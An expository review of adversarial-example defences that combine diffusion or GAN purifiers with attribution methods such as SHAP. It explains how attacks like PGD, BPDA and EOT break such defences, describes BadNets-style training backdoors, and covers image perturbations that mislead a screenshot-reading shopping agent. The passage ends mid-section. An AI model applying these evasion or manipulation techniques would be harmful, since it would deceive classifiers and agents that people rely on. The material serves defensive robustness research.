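# Adversarial defences that combine generative models with explanation methods

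## Adversarial inputs, generative models and explanation methods

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as a photograph, a record of network traffic or a passage of text. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model mislabel it. Researchers found more than a decade ago that changes too faint for a person to notice can cause such errors in neural networks. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) judge that these networks are still far less robust than human vision.

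Some adversarial defences combine a generative model with an explanation method, both first developed for other purposes. A generative model learns what ordinary data look like and can produce new data of the same kind or rebuild a damaged input. An explanation method scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's decision. In the simplest hybrid defence, the explanation points to the part of the input that an attacker changed, and the generative model rebuilds that part.

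### What an attacker can change

Write x for the clean input, c* for its correct label and δ for the perturbation, which is the change the attacker adds. By the usual definition, x + δ is an adversarial example when two conditions hold:

arg max_c p(c | x + δ) ≠ c*  and  ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε

Under the first condition, the label the model gives the highest probability is no longer the correct one. The second limits the size of the change to a budget, ε. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, and the subscript p specifies which norm. With p = 2, the norm is ordinary straight-line distance. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) defines the p = ∞ norm as the largest change to any single pixel, however many other pixels change.

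The most common budget in this field is 8/255 in the p = ∞ norm. A digital colour image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can change each of those whole numbers by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Some papers write the same budget as 0.031. The attacker may change every pixel, which means 3,072 numbers per image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. One undefended network that Salvatore and colleagues examined labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none of them once an attacker has this budget.

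Researchers still disagree about why such small perturbations can fool a network. Some attribute it to the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances, others to their reliance on features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted. Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation: natural photographs of one class vary along only about 20 independent directions, while the images that a standard network confidently assigns to that class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available. A region with that many dimensions passes close to almost any image, so a small change to a picture of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, they found that robustness fell as the dimension of this region rose, which is consistent with their explanation but does not rule out the others.

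Norm budgets are a convenient way to limit the attacker, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call them highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats. They still argue that a model that fails under these limits will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings. Outside images, the natural limits are different. Someone disguising a malicious program doesn't need to keep the edits invisible, but the program must still do its harm. In text, where no edit is infinitely small, attackers misspell words, alter punctuation, or swap words and characters, as Baniecki and Biecek (2023) describe in their survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

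An adversarial patch is a localised region, visible rather than faint, that an attacker designs to control a model's output. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) optimised a pattern over many images, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work wherever it appeared. A network labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when they placed the printed sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a patch made without training over random positions. It changed a model's answer about a red traffic light from "stop" to "go", but would probably fail as a physical sticker because it had to sit in exactly the right place.

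A backdoor trigger can look much like an adversarial patch, but it exploits a fault that the attacker planted in the model during training. The attacker usually does this by adding mislabelled examples with a chosen pattern to the training data, and the finished model behaves normally until that pattern appears. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built a traffic-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow Post-it note on them. Its accuracy on clean signs dropped by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested it on clean signs would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. Almost any pattern can be a trigger, because the attacker trains the model to respond to it.

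Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's full design and parameters. A black-box attacker knows neither and can at most send inputs and observe outputs, while a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Carlini and colleagues insist that a defence should hold up against an attacker who knows how it works, following the security principle that a method's safety should not depend on keeping the method secret. The defence can still legitimately keep secret any random numbers it generates afresh each time it is used.

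White-box access matters because it gives the attacker gradients. The loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets worse, and its gradient with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard white-box attack, follows it repeatedly. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use, each step is

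x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_t, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label and α the step size. Every pixel moves by α in the harmful direction, and the projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the budget. It takes few steps. In NVIDIA's traffic-light example, a faint perturbation over the whole image had already pushed the score for "go" above the score for "stop" by the eighth step.

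### Generative models

An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses the input into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that list. Training minimises the reconstruction error, the distance between the input and the rebuilt version. Because the list is so short, the model can keep only what typical data have in common. This relies on the assumption, which *ARES* (2022) spells out, that real data occupy a small, low-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs. An autoencoder trained only on normal data therefore rebuilds normal data well and unfamiliar data badly. A defence can pass on the rebuilt input in place of the original, in the hope that compression removed the perturbation, or it can flag inputs with a large reconstruction error. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) lists both uses among the typical applications.

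Generative adversarial networks, or GANs, come from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator turns random numbers into synthetic data, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given sample is real. Training improves the two against each other, which the inventors compared to a contest between counterfeiters and police. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, the contest ends when the generator's output matches the real data and the discriminator can do no better than 50%. In practice the generator can collapse onto a few repetitive outputs if its training runs too far ahead of the discriminator's. (The word "adversarial" refers here to this contest and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.)

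Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, started from a fixed process that adds a little random noise to an image at each of 1,000 steps, until nothing of the image remains. They then trained a network to predict the noise in a partly noised image. Repeatedly subtracting a portion of the predicted noise turns pure noise into a new image. A defence can start this denoising partway through, by adding some noise to a suspect image and then running the remaining steps. The amount of noise has to be chosen carefully.

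Purification is the general term for passing an input through a generative model to remove a perturbation before classification. Inpainting is more local, because the model fills a removed region of an image from its surroundings and leaves the rest unchanged. It is also used outside security, and *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (2026) surveys the diffusion-based methods for medical images.

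### Explanation methods

These defences mostly use feature attributions as their explanation methods. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature attribution as a vector of scores that give each input feature's importance for a single prediction. When the features are pixels, the scores form an attribution map that can be overlaid on the image.

The simplest attribution is the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input. A pixel scores high if a small change to it would change the output a lot. One backward pass produces the whole map, though the result is often speckled and hard to interpret. The map is closely related to the gradient that PGD follows, since both are derivatives of what the model computes with respect to its input.

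Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which are image models that compute grids of activations. Each grid responds to some kind of visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids from a late layer, weights each by how strongly the score for the chosen class depends on it, and adds them up. The resulting heat map is smooth and coarse, so it is better at showing which region mattered than which pixels did.

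LIME needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the scores. The formula only has to hold near that input, so LIME can explain one decision of a complicated model without describing the whole model.

SHAP also uses altered copies of the input, but it divides the credit by a rule from game theory that treats each feature as a player and the prediction as the outcome of the game. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the method as dividing the difference between this prediction and the average prediction among the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only one solution in a broad class of additive scores has a certain set of desirable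 properties.

Suppose a network monitor gives the average record a 10% probability of being an attack, and gives one particular record 80%. That record is unusual in two ways, with a very high number of connections and a very low rate of successful logins. The monitor's output is 40% given only the connection count and 20% given only the login rate. The connection count therefore adds 30 points when it comes first (from 10 to 40) and 60 when it comes second (from 20 to 80), and its SHAP value is the average, 45 points. The login rate adds 10 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is 25. The two values sum to 70 points, the gap between 10% and 80%. A gradient would measure only how much the output would change if the connection count rose slightly, which could be close to zero if the output had already levelled off.

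A defence uses such scores to build a mask, which marks the parts of the input it will treat. The mask usually includes every feature whose score passes some threshold. The defence therefore relies heavily on the scores, but attackers can manipulate explanations as well as labels.

### How researchers measure a defence

Standard accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that a model classifies correctly, and a defence that rebuilds its inputs usually lowers it. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Some papers report attack success rate instead. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines success rate over only the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and accuracy under attack over all inputs. Under these definitions, a model with 90% standard accuracy has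 45% robust accuracy against an attack with a 50% success rate.

Robust accuracy also depends on the budget, the largest perturbation allowed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues for reporting the full curve of accuracy against perturbation size, because a figure at one budget gives only one point on it. An input counts as robust only if no perturbation within the budget changes its predicted label. Researchers can't check every perturbation, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the inputs whose labels don't change. The resulting figure is an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

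Evaluating a defence that detects attacks also requires its false positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Even a small rate can produce many false alarms. If 100 inputs in a million are attacks, a detector with a 5% false positive rate wrongly flags about 50,000 clean inputs.

An adaptive attack is one that its designer has fitted to the defence it faces. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without one to be of very limited use, since existing attacks were tuned against existing defences and may fail against a new one for trivial reasons. Four tests appear throughout the literature:

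- PGD measures how many inputs survive a repeated gradient search within the budget.
- AutoAttack measures how many survive four different attacks run with fixed settings: two self-adjusting versions of PGD, another white-box attack, and a black-box attack that relies on queries alone.
- BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation) measures robustness when a defence contains a step with no usable gradient, by running that step as normal and substituting a similar, smoother function only when computing the gradient.
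- EOT (expectation over transformation) measures robustness when a defence or its surroundings involve chance, by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

How robust a defence appears can depend on the attack used to test it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven appeared robust because their gradients misled the attack, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Expectation over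 Transformation (EOT) came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied angles. BPDA and EOT matter particularly for hybrid defences, because a generative model in front of a classifier often makes gradients hard to compute, and diffusion models also add randomness.

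### The case for combining the two

The argument for hybrid defences rests on four premises.

1. A generative model can restore what an attack changed. The model has learned from clean data, so whatever it rebuilds should resemble clean data and lack the attacker's pattern.
2. An attack leaves a trace in the explanation. If altered pixels or words now drive the decision, their scores should stand out, or the map as a whole should differ from the maps of clean inputs.
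3. The trace shows where to restore. Attribution scores belong to particular features, so a defence can convert them into a mask, rebuild what lies under it and leave the rest of the input untouched.
4. Defeating both parts at once is hard. The attacker must find one input that keeps its wrong label after the rebuilding and also produces an explanation that gives nothing away.

Defences differ in how many of these conditions they require. All four must hold when a defence uses explanations to choose what to regenerate, because the attribution map supplies the mask and an inpainting or diffusion model regenerates the area inside it. Text defences often work the same way, using a language model to rewrite the words that an explanation has marked as suspicious.

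Another design trains an autoencoder or GAN on the attribution maps of clean inputs and treats a map that the model reconstructs poorly as a sign of attack. This detector doesn't repair inputs, so it doesn't need to know where the attacker changed them, but it does need attacked inputs to produce unusual maps. In other systems, the explanation only informs people. The generative model cleans or screens the input without using the explanation, and an analyst receives the attribution scores with the result.

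## Cleaning inputs with a generative model alone

According to premise 1, a generative model can restore what an attack changed. Researchers can test this without any explanation method by placing a generative model in front of a classifier and measuring the robust accuracy of the pair.

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, was an early defence of this kind. It used some autoencoders to reject inputs with a large reconstruction error and another to rebuild the inputs that remained. Later that year Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet with perturbations only slightly larger than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

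Defense-GAN (2018), by Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, used a GAN instead. For each input, it searches for the random numbers from which the generator produces the closest image, then classifies that image in place of the original. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke this defence only partially in 2018, with a 45% success rate on handwritten digits, though digits are easy images for a GAN. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) list the usual explanations for the weakness of early purifiers, all of which diffusion models seemed to address: GANs miss some of the variety in real images, some other generators produce poor images, and the process involves too little randomness.

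### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure, the method that Nie and colleagues introduced, first adds noise to the suspect image and then removes it. Write x_a for the attacked image. The first step is

x(t\*) = √α(t\*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t\*)) · ε

where ε is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with one random number for every pixel value. The noise time t\* runs from 0, which leaves the image alone, to 1, which leaves almost nothing but noise. The quantity α shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the noise time grows. Its formula is α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds), where β is the rate at which the process adds noise.

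DiffPure usually uses a noise time of 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Under the standard noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90, so DiffPure multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. Diffusion models scale pixel values to between −1 and 1, and on that scale the common perturbation budget of 8/255 is about 0.063. The noise at each pixel is typically about five times as large as the perturbation.

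That comparison makes the defence look slightly stronger than it is. A perturbation works because thousands of tiny changes push the classifier the same way. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the maximum allowed, the changes form a vector of length 3.3 after scaling, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The perturbation's overall pattern therefore survives, even though the noise hides the change to each individual pixel.

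The second step runs the diffusion model backwards from t\* to 0, following the equation

dx̂ = [ f(x̂, t) − g(t)² ∇ log p_t(x̂) ] dt + g(t) dw̄

Here p_t is the distribution of clean images after noising to time t. The gradient of its logarithm, which a trained network estimates, points towards images that are more probable at that noise level. The term f reverses the shrinking of the image, g sets the size of each correction, and dw̄ adds a little random noise. A numerical solver solves the equation in many small steps, and the final image goes to an ordinary classifier, which needs no retraining. Training the diffusion model requires no adversarial examples either, so in principle DiffPure works against attacks that nobody anticipated.

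Nie and colleagues prove that the distribution of attacked images and the distribution of clean images move closer together as the noise time grows. They measure the gap by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The theorem concerns whole distributions, and it leaves open how much noise a particular image needs. Their second theorem concerns single images. With high probability,

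‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖ε_a‖ + √(e^(2γ(t\*)) − 1) · C_δ + γ(t\*) · C_s

where x is the clean image, x̂(0) the purified one, ε_a the perturbation, γ(t\*) half the integral of β up to the noise time, and C_δ and C_s constants. The last two terms grow with the noise time, which is the reason for keeping it short. The first term is the perturbation at full size, whatever the noise time. The theorem therefore limits how much damage purification can add, and is silent on whether the purified image ends up any closer to the clean one than the attacked image was.

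Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much removes the object along with it. Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, tabulate the trade-off for DiffPure on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Noise time | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 73.96% | 40.63% |
| 0.3 | 72.85% | 48.24% |
| 0.4 | 61.71% | 41.67% |

Raising the diffusion time from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers standard accuracy by about one point and raises robust accuracy by more than seven. Raising it again to 0.4 lowers both. At 0.4, under the standard schedule, the noise has a weight of 0.90 and the image 0.44, so the diffusion model has to generate much of the image content itself. Lee and Kim (2023) found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, where standard accuracy fell steadily with more noise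 while robust accuracy at first rose.

DiffPure applies the same noise level to the whole image. If the attack is concentrated in one region and the fine detail that identifies the object is in another, a single level has to be a compromise between removing the attack and preserving the detail. Some defences therefore vary the noise by region.

### What better tests found

In DiffPure's first results, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points higher on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet, than the best classifiers hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). They tested DiffPure against adaptive attacks. Earlier purification papers had mostly relied on black-box attacks or approximate gradients, because an exact gradient has to pass through every denoising step and the memory it needs grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues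 used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs the same memory however many steps there are.

The adjoint method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim instead computed the gradient directly, using a shortened version of the purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.38% when they attacked it with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with direct gradients. They also tested GDMP, a related purifier that steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input. Its robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with direct gradients.

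In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) then computed exact gradients through the full purifier, recalculating intermediate results as needed to save memory. They averaged each gradient over ten random runs and attacked 1,024 images. The table compares their results with the earlier ones, all for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Source of the figure | DiffPure | GDMP |
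|---|---|---|
| Originally claimed | 70.64% | 90.10% |
| Lee and Kim, shortened purifier | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Liu and colleagues, exact gradients | 55.96% | 40.97% |
| Liu and colleagues, longer attack | 48.93% | not given |

The longer attack took 200 steps instead of 20 and averaged over 20 random runs. Its figure for DiffPure is within about two points of Lee and Kim's, so two groups that computed gradients differently both found a robust accuracy a little under 50%. That is far below the original claim, but far above the zero that the same type of classifier scored without a purifier.

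Part of the original overestimate came from the test software. Liu and colleagues found a bug in the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. It stopped attacking an image after a single wrong answer, even though a randomised defence can answer wrongly by chance and then correctly the next time. After they fixed the bug, AutoAttack's figure for DiffPure fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, almost the same as their own.

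Results are worse on larger images, even with a smaller perturbation budget. On ImageNet at 4/255, Liu and colleagues measured 46.92% robust accuracy for diffusion purification under the shorter attack and 35.31% under the longer one. Standard accuracy was 80.31%. The longer test took eight GPUs about a week for 1,024 images. Such long computing times help explain why weak tests persisted, and they also hinder attackers, though only temporarily.

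### What purification does to an image

If DiffPure worked by removing the perturbation, it should work about equally well whether or not the attacker could predict the noise. Liu and colleagues tested this on a version with a smaller network by varying which random draws the attacker knew. Robust accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker knew none of them, 45.41% when the attacker knew only the initial noise, 35.25% with only the noise from the denoising steps, and 16.80% with both.

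They conclude that randomness is the main source of the protection. An attacker can average over many runs, but the best direction on average poorly matches the best direction in any one run. The 16.80% figure measures how much of the robustness comes from cleaning alone, which is roughly a third. It is not a fair estimate of how the defence would perform in use, since a defender may keep the random draws secret.

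Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purifying attacked CIFAR-10 images moved them further from the clean originals. The average straight-line distance from the original rose from 1.077 to 3.641, and the largest change to any pixel value rose from 0.031 to 0.316 on a scale of 0 to 1. A standard score of visual similarity to the originals fell from 0.965 to 0.796. The same pattern appeared with several types of attack, with ImageNet photographs, and with random noise in place of an attack.

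A greater distance from the original image rules out the simplest account of purification, in which the diffusion model restores that image. It does not by itself prove that the attack survived, because the model also redraws harmless texture. Liu and Wei also tested a weaker account, in which purified images as a group come to resemble clean images as a group. They found that this happens, but the purifiers that produced the closest resemblance were not consistently the most robust.

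Their own explanation combines randomness with what they call compression. They took many slightly altered copies of one image, each about 1.0 from their centre. Purifying the copies with different random draws increased this distance to 3.28, while using the same draws for every copy reduced it to 0.24. For a fixed set of draws, then, the purifier turns nearly all versions of an image, attacked or not, into almost the same output. That output is not the clean image, and it changes with the draws. Purifiers that compressed the copies more strongly remained more robust when the draws were fixed.

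A third study, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), examined purification at individual pixels. The researchers added random noise to an image and recorded how each purifier's output changed. They called a pixel purified if its output hardly changed, smooth if its output always shifted in the same direction however the input had changed, and sensitive if its output still depended on the input change. Many pixels were smooth and fewer were purified. Wang and colleagues infer that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and mostly smooths it into a consistent shift. They tested random noise rather than attacks, so the finding is only suggestive for adversarial perturbations.

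The three studies use different methods, but they all indicate that "restore" in premise 1 is too strong a word. A diffusion model moves the image to a nearby version on which the perturbation has less influence, but it doesn't recover the original pixels. The change is unpredictable enough to hinder an attacker. This may be enough for a classifier that only has to recognise a dog, but tasks that depend on exact details, such as reading small print, are harder.

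Wang and colleagues found that different purifiers tend to leave the same parts of an image sensitive, so an attack prepared against one may work against others. They prepared attacks on a simple diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested them on other purifiers, all in front of the same classifier. With ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 4/255, the attacks succeeded on 63.6% of images behind DiffPure, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary attack on the classifier alone. The average across all eight purifiers, which included blurring and JPEG compression, was 79.5%. (The published average of 80.4% also counts the classifier with no purifier.) Keeping the exact purifier secret is therefore weak protection if the attacker can obtain a similar one.

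### DiffBreak, TARO and the best current results

Norm budgets allow only small changes to each pixel. DiffBreak (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) instead tests purifiers against low-frequency perturbations, which vary smoothly across broad areas of the image, unlike the fine-grained changes of a typical attack. A trained network scores how similar the original and altered images look, and the score must stay within a bound. Single pixels can change by more than 8/255 as long as the picture still looks similar. Such changes resemble natural variation in a photograph, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them.

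In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) report that a DiffPure variant scored 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this test, so diffusion purification can fail completely against changes outside the usual budget. The result isn't directly comparable with the 55.96% from the small-norm tests, because the two attackers are allowed different changes. Attack success also depends on the size of the perceptual bound. When Wang and colleagues limited DiffBreak to the same perceptual distance as their own attack, and again prepared the images on a different purifier, DiffBreak succeeded against DiffPure 53.0% of the time.

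TARO itself drops the single pass of noising and denoising and searches for a clean image step by step. At each step it makes a heavily noised and a lightly noised copy of the current image and has the diffusion model estimate a clean image from each. It then moves the current image towards the target

u = u_c + γ (u_f − u_c)

where u_c is the estimate from the heavily noised copy and u_f the estimate from the lightly noised one. Heavy noise suppresses the attack but blurs the details that identify the object, while light noise keeps those details and may keep some of the attack. The number γ controls how much detail goes back in. Robust accuracy was 73.56% with γ at 0.5, 87.04% at 1.5 and 55.79% at 3.0, so the trade-off that DiffPure faces with its noise time reappears here in another setting.

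Wesego and Rooshenas ran several tests on CIFAR-10. TARO-2 uses two noise levels, and TARO-2-AA adds a second model that has learned what typical perturbations look like. Dashes mark combinations for which the paper reports no figure.

| Test | DiffPure or variant | TARO-2 | TARO-2-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with EOT, p = ∞, 8/255 | 51.25% | 88.27% | 86.91% |
| PGD with EOT, p = 2, 0.5 | 82.11% | 69.21% | 88.19% |
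| AutoAttack with EOT through the full purifier | – | 71.09% | 87.50% |
| DiffBreak, low-frequency | 0.0% | – | 90.10% |

A version with three noise levels reached 88.57%, the highest figure in the first test. But both PGD tests approximated the gradient through the purifier in a single step. When the attack followed the whole process, plain TARO-2 dropped to 71.09%, a fall similar to DiffPure's. TARO-2-AA was more robust, but it was trained on examples of attacks, so it loses some of the appeal of a purifier that needs no knowledge of them. The samples were also small, with 128 images for AutoAttack and 64 for DiffBreak. TARO probably improves on DiffPure, but the size of the improvement is uncertain until other groups have attacked it.

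Liu and colleagues instead continued training DiffPure's diffusion model on images containing adversarial perturbations, which they reshaped to resemble the random noise that diffusion models are trained to remove. Robust accuracy rose from 55.96% to 62.11%, and from 48.93% to 55.76% under the longer attack. With a newer diffusion model and a larger classifier, it reached 69.63%. The retrained models also did better when the attacker knew all the random draws, so at least part of the gain came from better cleaning rather than added randomness.

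In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) report the best results so far on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using a different kind of generative model, a masked autoencoder. It hides some patches of an image and rebuilds them from the visible ones, using attention weights that express how relevant each visible patch is to each hidden one. They found that a faint perturbation badly disrupts these weights. The model normally rebuilds a patch from similar ones, but in an attacked image it draws on distant, unrelated patches, so the reconstruction deteriorates even though the image looks unchanged to a person. Their defence adjusts the input until the relations between patches stabilise. The finding casts some doubt on premise 1, because a perturbation designed to fool a classifier also misled the generative model.

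Li and Kainz (2026), in *ShapePuri*, report the highest ImageNet result in this group of papers, with 84.06% standard accuracy and 81.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. They call the method purification, but it uses no generative model. It trains a classifier on attacked images with the outlines of objects emphasised, and only that classifier runs in use. Their comparison table lists DiffPure at 73.02% robust accuracy on ImageNet, about twice what Liu and colleagues measured for diffusion purification under their longer attack. The two attacks probably differed greatly in strength, so rankings that mix results from several papers are not very reliable.

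### Purification for AI agents that read screenshots

Most of these tests use small photographs with one object in the middle. An AI agent that shops on the web or operates a computer instead sees a full-resolution page with many elements, where the right action may depend on one product photo or a few letters. Anyone who supplies an image to such a page can try to manipulate the agent.

In November 2026, Lin, Guo and colleagues published *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, the first study of diffusion purifiers in this setting. Their agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images and text. In one task, the agent had to pick a requested product from five on a shop page, while the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product. The perturbation budget was 64/255, eight times the usual one, so the changes were plainly visible, but people could still recognise the products.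 Lin and colleagues also made the perturbations survive the compression and resizing that images undergo on the web. In the other task, the agent answered questions about text in photographs.

The main purifier was a fast version of the method of Pei and colleagues, which adds more noise where a model's attention is highest. With this purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of 60 attacked shop pages, against attackers who knew the agent's model but not the defence. The purifier lowered accuracy on clean pages by 3.0 points. Simple treatments such as JPEG compression, set to lower clean-page accuracy by no more than that, gave at most 40.0% on the attacked pages. The purifier's advantage was similar on a separate set of pages and with a second model. The purifier took four denoising steps and about one second per pass, while the original 200-step procedure took 46 seconds and did no better.

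Existing purifiers shrink each input to the diffusion model's 256-by-256 input size, which lowered accuracy on the text task by 35.7 points even without an attack. Lin and colleagues instead cut the image into overlapping tiles and purified each at its original resolution, which reduced the loss to 4.0 points when they combined 20 random purifications by majority vote. With a different rule for combining results, the same purifier lowered accuracy by 10.8 points.

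The purifier's robust accuracy on shop pages was 87.5% against the full set of prepared attacks, but fell to at most 57.5% against an attacker who knew the defence. For JPEG compression, it fell from 40.0% to 8.3%. Raising the noise outside the high-attention area brought the purifier back up to 80.8%, but reduced accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. Removing the attention mask made no clear difference against attackers who did not know the defence, which suggests that the purifier's robustness came from the overall amount of noise.

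Lin and colleagues also found that, for their low-frequency attacks, purification left a median of 91% of the perturbation's energy in the product photo, yet the agent usually chose the right product. This fits the evidence from classifiers that purification can weaken an attack without removing the perturbation.

They then tested which part of the page accounted for the lost accuracy. With the stronger noise setting, purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy on clean pages as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything except the photos hardly reduced it. The attacker alters the photos, but they also contain the details the agent needs. On pages like these, a defence that finds the right region and purifies only that region therefore preserves hardly any more accuracy than purifying the whole page.

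## Detecting attacks from explanations alone

According to premise 2, an attack leaves a trace in the explanation. Researchers can test this without a generative model by computing explanations for clean and attacked inputs and training a detector to tell the two sets of explanations apart.

### SHAP signatures

*When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) proposed an early detector of this kind. It distinguishes robust features, such as the wheels of a car, from non-robust features, which predict the label well but change drastically under a small perturbation. An attacker limited to small perturbations can hardly alter the wheels and has to change the non-robust features instead. The classifier should therefore rely on those features more heavily for attacked images than for clean ones.

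Fidel and colleagues' detector uses SHAP to score neurons instead of pixels. The neurons are in the classifier's second-to-last layer, where they respond to high-level features, and each gets one value per class. Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 64 neurons in that layer and ten classes, so every image gets a list of 640 numbers, which they call its signature. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the signature has 1,280 numbers.

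They then attacked both classifiers with many methods, including PGD, its single-step predecessor FGSM (the fast gradient sign method), and the C&W attack of Carlini and Wagner, which treats the search for a small successful perturbation as an optimisation problem. They kept only the attacked images that received the attacker's chosen label. A small neural network learned to separate clean signatures from attacked ones, using about 30,000 CIFAR-10 images for training and 17,000 for testing.

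Fidel and colleagues report their results as AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked image a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector reached 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. It did just as well on attacks missing from its training data, with 0.965 and 0.973. However, the researchers left out only one combination of algorithm and norm at a time, so the training data could still include the same algorithm with a different norm.

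The detector may be picking up signatures that mix patterns from two classes, as in one of Fidel and colleagues' examples. Drawn as a grid, the signatures of clean car images had five distinctive rows. An attacked car image that the classifier labelled "cat" kept two of these rows and gained part of a cluster typical of cats. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the two surviving rows correspond to robust features of cars, which the attack could not change.

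All of these attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. Fidel and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work, saying they would not be trivial because the SHAP calculation is not differentiable. Non-differentiability is weak protection, since attackers can use BPDA to get past steps without a usable gradient.

Bhusal and colleagues tried a much simpler detector. They used the plain gradient as the explanation, measured how widely its scores were spread, and flagged images whose spread fell on the wrong side of a threshold. With the better of two measures of spread, 99.4% of the flagged MNIST images were attacked, and the detector caught 93.6% of the PGD attacks. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 99.6% and 93.5%.

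The rule did not carry over between the datasets. The better measure for MNIST's digits was the worse one for CIFAR-10's photographs, and high values of one measure indicated an attack on MNIST, while low values did on CIFAR-10. The signal also disappeared with another explanation method, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the input. Bhusal and colleagues add that the approach is unsuitable for images as large as those in ImageNet and can't detect C&W attacks.

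### Attribution shifts in network traffic

An intrusion detection system classifies records of network traffic as normal or as some type of attack. Each record has a few dozen named features, such as the number of connections or packet size, so it is easy to list the features that mattered most to a classification and see whether the list changes under adversarial attack.

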